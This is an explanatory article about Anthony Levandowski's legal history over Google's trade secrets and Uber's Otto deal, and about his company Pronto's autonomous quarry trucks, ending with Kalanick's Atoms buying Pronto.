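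Waymo, as Google's car project was called from December 2016, argued in court that nobody would pay $680 million for a company with few assets unless they were buying stolen trade secrets. Uber replied that it had "purchased talent, not technology". The milestones support Uber's claim to some extent, since they made most of the price a payment for future work, but a team could also reach its milestones faster by using another company's designs.

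### The indemnity and the Stroz report

On the day it agreed to buy Otto, Uber took on much of the risk that Google would sue. Apparate, an Uber affiliate, agreed to indemnify Levandowski and four colleagues by paying their legal costs and losses from certain claims. Uber guaranteed part of that promise, according to Levandowski's bankruptcy lawyers, Keller and Silveira (2022), in *Motion Pursuant to 11 U.S.C. §§ 105(a) and 363(b)*.

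Lawyers for Uber and Otto had hired Stroz Friedberg, a digital forensics firm, in March 2016 to find out whether the same five people had kept Google's information or broken their duties to Google. The firm interviewed them and copied their computers, phones and online accounts.

Levandowski told the investigators he had found five disks at home containing Google source code, lidar files and engineering documents. He said he reported them to Uber at a meeting on March 11. In his account, Poetzscher told him to keep the disks, while Kalanick wanted nothing to do with them and told him to "do what he needed to do". Levandowski then took them to a shredding company in Oakland. Ron, however, recalled that the instruction to keep the disks came in a later phone call, after Levandowski had destroyed them.

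The investigators could not confirm that Levandowski had shredded the disks. Nobody at the shredding company recognised his photograph. The only matching receipt was dated March 14 and had an illegible signature. It was for five disks, and the customer had paid in cash.

Levandowski's laptop still held about 50,000 Google work e-mails from 2014, and Stroz Friedberg found it "difficult to believe" that he did not know how much he had kept. In December 2015, about 24,000 files, apparently source code and electronic designs for self-driving cars, were moved from a desktop folder to the laptop's trash. The investigators accepted that such deletions might have been an honest attempt to remove Google's material before he left. They were more critical of what he did once he knew about the investigation. On March 9 he told Ron to delete all their messages that night, and on March 22 he tried to empty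 his laptop's trash while he was at the investigators' office.

Stroz Friedberg found no evidence that Levandowski had passed Google's data to Otto or anyone else. However, the disks were gone, and the investigators could not tell whether the roughly 176,000 source code files on the five employees' devices belonged to Google, so they did not review them further.

The final report is dated August 5, 2016, but Uber's outside lawyers received interview notes and early forensic results in April, as the company prepared to sign the deal to buy Otto. Uber therefore knew when it bought the company that Levandowski had kept confidential Google files, regardless of what it knew about their contents.

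### Waymo v. Uber

In December 2016, a Waymo parts supplier accidentally copied a Waymo engineer on an e-mail with a drawing of a circuit board for Uber's lidar. The board looked very similar to Waymo's design. On February 23, 2017, Waymo sued Uber, Otto and Otto Trucking in federal court in San Francisco.

Waymo alleged that Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files (9.7 GB) before leaving Google, and that Uber was using Waymo's trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Levandowski was not a defendant, but Google was already pursuing him in a separate arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case.

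In March 2017 Levandowski invoked his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, which left Uber without the witness who could best explain what had happened to the files. By mid-May the judge, William Alsup, had referred the matter to federal prosecutors, a step the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette called unusual. That month Alsup also barred Levandowski from working on lidar at Uber and ordered the company to disclose its discussions of the technology. Uber fired Levandowski at the end of May for not cooperating with its own investigation of Waymo's claims.

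Levandowski also tried to keep the Stroz report out of the case. Axios' *The due diligence report at center of Waymo-Uber case* (2017) reports that he appealed and lost.

Uber argued that the files had never reached it. In a statement quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Uber's Internal Investigation Into Allegedly Stolen Trade Secrets Was Just Made Public*, the company said that 60 hours of inspecting its facilities, source code, documents and computers had turned up no Google material. The inspection is evidence that Uber did not hold copies of the files, but it is weaker evidence about the circuit board, because an engineer can reproduce a design from memory or from a file on a personal laptop.

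The trial began on February 5, 2018, and Kalanick testified. The companies settled on the fifth day, before the jury reached a verdict. Uber agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information in its hardware, according to Fortune's *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet's Waymo Unit* (2018), and gave Waymo's side 0.34% of its equity. The usual figure of $245 million for that stake is based on a $72 billion valuation of Uber. At the $33 a share that investors had recently offered, the stake was worth closer to $170 million.

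### The criminal case

In August 2019 a federal grand jury indicted Levandowski on 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, each punishable by up to ten years in prison. Pronto, the company he was running, replaced him as chief executive.

Prosecutors alleged that Levandowski had taken circuit board schematics, instructions for installing and testing lidar, and an internal tracking document. They also alleged that he was already involved with two competitors at the time, 280 Systems and Tyto LiDAR, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2019). Otto bought Tyto LiDAR in May 2016.

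Levandowski reached a plea agreement in March 2020 and pleaded guilty that August to one count, which concerned a spreadsheet called "Chauffeur TL weekly updates – Q4 2015" that tracked the project's goals, measurements and weekly progress. In 2016, Stroz Friedberg had found a copy in his downloads folder that was last opened on February 24, four weeks after he left Google.

Besides the theft of one spreadsheet, he admitted downloading thousands of Project Chauffeur files to his personal laptop as he prepared to leave, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. He also admitted that the spreadsheet was a trade secret, that he took it to benefit himself and Uber, and that a reasonable estimate of the loss was up to $1.5 million. The office's summary of the plea includes no admission that Uber received the files. Prosecutors dropped the other 32 counts, so no court decided whether the lidar files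 were trade secrets or whether he had stolen them.

The prosecutors still used the wider conduct to argue for a heavier sentence. They asked for 27 months in prison, while Levandowski asked for home confinement because of COVID-19, according to Transport Topics' *Anthony Levandowski Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison*. Alsup, who had also presided over the civil case, sentenced him to 18 months, fined him $95,000 and ordered him to pay Waymo $756,499.22 in restitution. "This is the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", Alsup said. He refused a lighter sentence because it would give "a green light to every future brilliant engineer to steal trade secrets", as The Robot Report quoted him.

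Alsup let Levandowski stay out of prison until the pandemic eased. Levandowski never served his sentence because Trump gave him a full pardon on January 20, 2021, the last day of Trump's first term. The White House (2021) listed 13 supporters, including the investor Peter Thiel, Oculus founder Palmer Luckey, former Hollywood agent Michael Ovitz and the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg. It justified the pardon by saying that Levandowski had "paid a significant price for his actions" and planned to use his talents for the public good.

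The statement quoted Alsup calling him a "brilliant, groundbreaking engineer that our country needs" but left out what the judge had said about the crime. It also described the conviction as a single count "arising from civil litigation". The lawsuit led to the investigation, but Levandowski took the spreadsheet a year before Waymo sued.

### The $179 million award

The pardon had no effect on what Levandowski owed Google. Google had begun arbitration against him under his employment contracts in October 2016, two months after Uber announced the Otto purchase and four months before Waymo sued. Google accused him of disloyalty, breach of contract and unfair competition, largely over the recruitment of its staff.

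The panel ruled for Google in December 2019, and its findings went further than Levandowski's guilty plea. According to Blumenstiel's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), a ruling in Levandowski's bankruptcy case, the panel found that he had formed companies that used Google's confidential information to compete with it while he still worked there. It also found that he had secretly negotiated with Uber and recruited Google employees for Otto.

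About $120 million of the arbitration award was pay that Levandowski had to return, out of about $134 million in salary and bonuses Google had paid him over nearly nine years. The returned pay included the bonuses tied to the car project's value. The rest of the award was interest and legal fees. On March 4, 2020, a state court confirmed the award and entered judgment for $179,047,998.64, and Levandowski filed for bankruptcy within hours.

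Business Insider reported that Ron, who was also part of the arbitration, settled with Google for $9.7 million and that Uber paid the whole amount. Uber at first covered Levandowski's legal costs, but in April 2018, days before the final arbitration hearing, it told him it would seek the money back because he had refused to testify. In July 2020 he sued Uber to make it pay the judgment under the indemnity. Uber denied owing him anything and countersued, accusing him of fraud.

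Uber also accused him of sheltering his wealth from creditors, according to FreightWaves' *Uber, judge skeptical of Levandowski's tactics to protect wealth from creditors*. One dispute was over a charitable trust that he set up seven weeks after Google began the arbitration and funded with $7 million. Uber and Google both argued that the money should go to his creditors.

### The settlement and its tax bill

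The three sides settled on February 10, 2022, four days before a ten-day trial over the indemnity was due to start. Uber agreed to pay Google an undisclosed amount and to pay $2 million to Levandowski's bankruptcy estate. Levandowski guaranteed that Google would receive a further $25 million to $30 million, and bankruptcy could not release him from that commitment. The trust agreed to return the $7 million. The *Settlement Agreement* (2022) ended the indemnity, and no party admitted that another's position was valid.

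Levandowski then asked the bankruptcy court to rule that Uber's payment to Google was not taxable income for him. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and California's Franchise Tax Board opposed him. If the payment was taxable, he could owe about $5 million in tax for every $10 million Uber paid, before any deductions, because the top federal and California rates add up to about 50%.

Judge Hannah Blumenstiel approved his bankruptcy plan in April 2022 and at first agreed with him about the tax. She compared the indemnity to insurance because Uber had investigated the risk through Stroz Friedberg and then taken it on, as an insurer would. The tax agencies appealed, and District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reversed the tax ruling and sent the question back in *In re Anthony Scott Levandowski* (2023).

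On January 24, 2025, Blumenstiel instead ruled that Uber's payment was income to Levandowski because it covered part of his debt to Google, even though he never received the money himself. He had also kept the benefit of the pay that the arbitrators had ordered him to return. The insurance comparison failed partly because Uber had not admitted in the settlement that the indemnity was binding, so the judge could not treat the money as a payment under it. Her order did not calculate the tax he owed or cancel the bankruptcy plan.

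## Pronto, from highway trucks to mines, 2018–2026

Levandowski founded Pronto in July 2018, five months after Uber and Waymo settled. His co-founder was Ognen Stojanovski, a lawyer and Stanford research scholar who had been his teammate in the DARPA race, according to CCJ's *Google, Otto and Uber expat Levandowski discusses his latest autonomous venture* (2019). Pronto's first product, Copilot, required truck drivers to stay awake, whereas Otto had wanted to let them sleep during highway driving.

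Copilot was a $4,999 driver-assistance system for heavy trucks, designed to fit trucks already on the road. It used cameras and radar to steer, brake and accelerate, and it monitored the driver's eyes, face and hands. If the driver nodded off, it could slow the truck and pull it onto the shoulder, according to FreightWaves' *Anthony Levandowski talks state of autonomous tech, his new startup Pronto*. Pronto could offer fleets safer and less tiring driving, but not the extra miles that Otto had promised.

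### Why he gave up lidar

Levandowski had worked with lidar and detailed maps for about a decade. He explained the change in a launch post, which Electrek's *Anthony Levandowski’s new Pronto.ai startup has already autonomously driven 3099 miles* (2018) quotes. He wrote that self-driving software could not predict what other road users would do, and that companies were trying to make up for this with ever more expensive hardware. Lidar and detailed maps show the present very precisely but do little to help predict the next few seconds.

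Levandowski told FreightWaves that no sensor "can tell you what's going to happen in two seconds". A truck at 62 mph travels 55 m in that time, roughly half its stopping distance, so it has to act on a guess about whether the car beside it will change lanes.

This shows that a self-driving vehicle needs more than lidar, but not that it can do without lidar. Cameras cannot show what will happen next either, and software that predicts a car's next move still needs the car's current position, which lidar measures directly. Cost is a better argument against lidar, since the lidar on Google's test cars had cost $80,000, 16 times the price of Copilot.

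He may also have had a legal reason to avoid lidar. In 2017 Judge Alsup had barred him from lidar work at Uber, and although the order did not cover later employers, a lidar company run by Levandowski would have invited another lawsuit from Waymo. His opinion of lidar had also changed quickly. In September 2016 he texted Kalanick that they had to "start calling Elon on his shit", referring to Tesla chief executive Elon Musk's claims about lidar, Inverse reported. Musk has called lidar a crutch. By the end of 2018 Levandowski was calling lidar and detailed maps "crutch technologies" too, according to Electrek.

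### San Francisco to New York

In October 2018 Levandowski rode in the driver's seat of a modified Prius from the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco to the George Washington Bridge in New York in less than four days. Pronto announced the 3,099-mile trip that December. Levandowski told The Guardian that he had not touched the wheel or pedals except at planned stops for rest and fuel.

Five months later he made a stronger claim, telling Roberts (2019) in *Q&A*, an interview for a trucking magazine, that he had made no control inputs at all, "not for fuel stops or overnight stays, or anything". The earlier version is more believable, because a system built to follow highways has no obvious way of pulling up to a fuel pump. The Guardian also reported that the car used only cameras, computers and basic digital maps, while Levandowski told Roberts that it used cameras and radar.

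Pronto's public evidence was a time-lapse video, which KQED went through frame by frame. The video shows the car's speed and lane, but it skips most of the journey, so a brief touch on the wheel could fall between two frames. Only a continuous recording or the car's control logs could rule that out.

The car often broke the speed limit. It crossed the Golden Gate Bridge at 55 mph in a 45 mph zone. Pronto's spokesperson, Alan Dunton, said it was keeping up with traffic and that driving 10 mph slower would have broken California law by obstructing other cars. A Highway Patrol officer said "absolutely not" when asked whether that argument held up.

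The video also shows the car staying in the left lane from the Sierra foothills, across the mountains and past Reno, while faster vehicles passed it on the right. Dunton said the team chose the left lane for much of the trip to reduce merges. Merging was a weakness. About 40 minutes into the trip, the Prius sped up to 72 mph on a ramp in Vallejo and stayed in the right lane until the lane ended. It then came up behind a slow dump truck and braked to 17 mph on the freeway. When The Guardian's reporter rode 48 miles in the car that December, Levandowski had to take over once because it failed to merge into busy traffic.

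CCJ adds that the crossing took a few attempts, which makes the successful one less impressive. A system that needed help at random, on average once every 2,000 miles, would still complete 3,099 miles without help about one time in five. The trip shows that Pronto's software could steer for very long stretches of highway, but not that a driver could safely have slept. Levandowski told Inverse that miles on empty roads do not show that a car can handle traffic in Los Angeles.

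### Robbie Miller and the first quarries

When prosecutors indicted Levandowski in August 2019, Pronto promoted its chief safety officer, Robbie Miller, to chief executive. Miller had followed Levandowski through Street View, 510 Systems, Google and Otto. When he left Uber in March 2018, he e-mailed colleagues, urging them to cut the self-driving test fleet by 85%. Five days later, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian.

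Miller's first problem was that Copilot was late. Levandowski had promised it for early 2019, but in September Miller was still saying he would deliver it to fleets by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pronto vows to deliver despite charges against founder* (2019). Miller admitted that taking the driver out would be more compelling, but said "the technology is not there yet".

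On a private site it nearly was. A Pronto customer that ran highway trucks and also hauled material in mines wanted the technology to drive its mine trucks with nobody on board. Stojanovski told the trade magazine International Mining that the team had assumed the big manufacturers had already solved this, but found that their systems needed a lot of hardware and were mostly for the very largest trucks. Many quarries have only five or six trucks, and some have two.

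Pronto started serious work on mining in late 2019 and was running unmanned loads in quarries by October 2020, as Stojanovski recounts in International Mining's *Pronto on next level fleet autonomy* (2022). The company therefore changed markets while Miller was chief executive and Levandowski was facing prison. Levandowski returned as chief executive in 2021, after his pardon, though he lists himself on his website as chief executive from 2018 with no gap.

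### How a truck drives itself around a quarry

A haul truck travels back and forth between a loader at the rock face and a crusher or dump. In 2021, Pronto launched its system for this work, then called A2B. Most of what follows is Pronto's own description, chiefly from International Mining's *Pronto AI to introduce its A2B autonomous mine haulage system* (2021) and the magazine's 2022 article.

Technicians fit an existing truck with cameras, a satellite receiver and a drive-by-wire kit, which lets a computer operate the steering, brakes and accelerator. Someone then drives the route once, and the system saves it and sends it wirelessly to the rest of the fleet. Staff can dispatch any truck along the route from a phone or tablet.

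As the truck drives, satellite positioning locates it on the saved route, and the cameras detect whatever has changed since the recording. Neural networks identify the drivable surface and the berms, the banks of earth along the edge of a haul road. They also classify obstacles, because a truck should stop for a person but not for every bit of debris. If an animal crosses the road and leaves it, the truck slows down without stopping.

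The loading point moves as the excavator works along the face, so the saved route cannot cover the last stretch. The loader operator holds the bucket up where the truck should stop, the system uses that position as the target, and the truck plans its own path there. The truck can also vary its path from trip to trip so that its wheels do not dig ruts.

Cameras cannot detect a pickup behind a bank of earth, so staff vehicles that enter the area carry a small transponder, which Pronto calls a Rover, to coordinate their movements with the driverless trucks. The system can use the public mobile network where the signal is good enough, and Pronto can add a private network where it is not.

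Levandowski founded Pollen Mobile in February 2022 to deal with such gaps in coverage. It is a decentralised mobile network, in which many separate participants provide the equipment instead of a single phone company. It runs on the Solana blockchain, a shared digital ledger. He says it grew out of the need for secure and reliable connections at remote sites, and it is probably the "private LTE company" that Stojanovski mentioned to International Mining later that year.

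Pronto says its software checks itself and the truck's critical systems hundreds of times a second and alerts staff to faults. Staff can stop one truck or the whole fleet remotely, and the supplier directory SourceHere lists all-stop buttons among the equipment.

It is less clear what Pronto's trucks do when the connection drops. The network company Cisco says that in autonomous haulage generally, a broken link triggers the emergency stop. Pronto said in 2021 that patchy networks and GPS did not compromise safety, which could mean that its trucks keep driving using their cameras or that they stop safely. The difference matters to a quarry owner, who loses production every time the fleet stops.

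### Why a quarry is easier than a road

Levandowski's main objection to driverless highway trucks was that software could not predict other drivers. A quarry is private land, so its owner can keep most other drivers out, put transponders in the remaining vehicles and tell their drivers how to behave. The Pribot had crossed the Bay Bridge behind a rolling police roadblock, which no city would provide every day, but a quarry owner can control traffic all the time.

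Lower speed also helps. At 20 mph, a loaded truck braking at a gentle 0.2 g stops in about 20 m, compared with more than 100 m for a highway truck braking twice as hard. If a haul truck's software can't interpret what is ahead, the truck can usually stop until someone checks, whereas stopping in a freeway lane creates a new danger. The trucks also drive the same few roads thousands of times, so staff soon learn where the trouble spots are and can repair the surface.

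Quarries have mud, dust, unmarked edges and roads that change from week to week. These are mostly problems of seeing the ground, and throughout his time at Pronto Levandowski had considered perception easier to solve than prediction. Moving to quarries let the company sell driverless trucks without first solving prediction, which he said was holding up the rest of the industry.

### Two million tons of limestone

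Pronto's best-documented deployment is at the Lake Bridgeport quarry in Texas, owned by the building materials company Heidelberg Materials. After a pilot at a neighbouring quarry in 2023, a fleet of Caterpillar and Komatsu trucks hauled more than two million tons of limestone there in about eight months. Pronto announced the figure in January 2026, and Heidelberg Materials (2026) confirmed it. At an assumed 70 tons per load, that is roughly 29,000 trips, or about 120 a day. The previous July, Caterpillar (2025) had celebrated one million tons hauled by its own system at a Virginia quarry.

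So the system can do a quarry's ordinary work for months. The tonnage does not measure how often staff had to step in, and neither company included that number or the fleet size in its announcement. Pronto claimed a "perfect safety record" in 2021, after less than a year of hauling without drivers.

The savings figures also come from the company itself. Its finance chief, Christian Kurasek, said in Equipment Finance News' *Pronto deploys autonomous haulage at Heidelberg quarry* that customers had reported fuel savings of more than 10%, productivity gains of up to 20% and life-cycle costs 10% to 15% lower. He also said the system pays for itself at quarries with as few as three trucks. Heidelberg directly supports one part of the business case, saying it struggles to recruit truck operators at Lake Bridgeport and many other sites.

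The two companies had signed a wider agreement in February 2025. It covers more than 100 trucks at more than a dozen of the group's almost 3,000 locations, according to Heidelberg Materials' *Driving global synergies*. By mid-2026 Heidelberg was aiming for 30 vehicles by the end of the year and more than 100 by the end of 2028, according to Equipment World's *Self-Driving Cat, Komatsu Dump Trucks Haul 2M Tons at Heidelberg Quarry* (2026). The next sites are in Indiana, Texas and Australia.

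In August 2025 Pronto also reached a deal with Komatsu, one of the manufacturers it had set out to undercut. Quarries can now add Pronto's system to Komatsu trucks they own or buy new ones with it installed, according to Global Mining Review's *Komatsu North America and Pronto launch autonomy solution for quarry size trucks*.

### Lidar comes back

In July 2025 Pronto bought SafeAI, which also automated heavy vehicles, using several kinds of sensor. Levandowski called the purchase a "talent and technology play". By then SafeAI had cut most of its staff after a large contract in Western Australia collapsed, according to *Pronto ‘officially’ acquired by Kalanick’s Atoms*, a report from the Australian mining technology site InvestMETS.

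The following February, Pronto introduced two versions of its system with lidar and radar for large mines. Lake Bridgeport and similar quarries would keep the cheaper camera version. "We don't use Lidar because we can't do Vision", Levandowski said, adding that the company used it where the physics required it.

His explanation was that a 400-ton truck has far more kinetic energy than a 100-ton one, so its sensors must detect objects farther away than cameras can. But a truck four times as heavy with four times the braking force stops in the same distance from the same speed. His argument holds if the largest trucks have weaker brakes for their weight or travel faster.

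Weather is the better reason for using lidar, though it contradicts the company's earlier marketing. In 2021 Pronto had called lidar "brittle" and said that A2B could drive in conditions that other systems and even people could not handle. Its technology chief, Cat Culkin, said in 2022 that cameras did slightly better than the human eye in fog and snow. By 2026 Pronto was warning that fog, dust and snow could frequently stop trucks that relied on cameras. Levandowski no longer dismissed lidar as a crutch, but he had not returned to the view of it he held at Google, since most of the trucks in Pronto's known deployments still used cameras alone.

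### His forecasts and Waymo's robotaxis

Levandowski wrote in December 2018 that driverless vehicles would not arrive "for many more years". In 2019 he argued that they needed a fundamental breakthrough in AI, and told FreightWaves that a truly driverless truck was "a really long time" away. In 2022 he still did not expect robotaxis to succeed widely any time soon.

Four years later, Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The 2022 forecast was wrong about city streets. Waymo also used lidar and detailed maps, so the equipment Levandowski dismissed in 2018 did not prevent the software from learning to predict traffic well enough.

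On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a closed construction zone and another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets for the second time that year. It had made corrections after similar incidents in May, but they had not been enough. Remote staff still help Waymo's cars when they run into trouble.

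Levandowski also told FreightWaves in 2019 that people are good at handling things they have never seen before and computers are not, and these failures fit that view. His explanation of the problem has held up better than his timetable, but it is impossible to settle whether Waymo's progress amounts to the breakthrough he was waiting for, because there is no agreed measure of one.

He was less cautious about AI in general. He founded a church, Way of the Future, to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based ...". Sources date its founding to 2015 or 2017, perhaps because it attracted little public attention before 2017. He closed it in 2021 and gave its funds, about $170,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation. He reopened it in 2023.

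### Kalanick buys Pronto

In March 2026 Travis Kalanick, who led Uber when it bought Otto, unveiled Atoms, a robotics company for the food, mining and transport industries. It grew out of City Storage Systems, the owner of a delivery-kitchen business that Kalanick had run in near secrecy for eight years. Kalanick, already Pronto's largest investor, said he was on the verge of buying the company (Ma, 2026, *Travis Kalanick sees benefits of being in stealth mode for 8 years*).

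Pronto confirmed the sale in April and became the core of a new division, Atoms Mining. Atoms did not announce its $1.7 billion funding round until July. *Kalanick raises $1.7B for Atoms, and Uber invests too* (Dina, 2026) reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round and that Uber took part. Some later reports reverse the order. For example, *Former Uber CEO Travis Kalanick is returning to the robotaxi race* (Wheatley, 2026) presents Pronto as one of the first things Atoms bought with the money.

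On September 6 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that Atoms was developing robotaxi technology and that Levandowski was leading the work. The newspaper also interviewed current and former staff of Atoms and Uber. Its sources put Uber's investment at $100 million and said the two companies had held preliminary talks about using the technology on Uber's network. Uber declined to comment.

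Atoms replied that it was "an industrial software company" with "no plans to enter the saturated robotaxi market". It added that Uber was a partner and might use Atoms technology in its ride business. Popa (2026) wrote in *Uber put $100m into Kalanick's Atoms, which hired Levandowski* that the two statements "sit oddly together". They are compatible if Atoms means only that it won't run its own taxi service, since it could still supply the driving system while Uber carried the passengers. The denial would then not address the most important part of the Financial Times report, Levandowski's return to self-driving cars.
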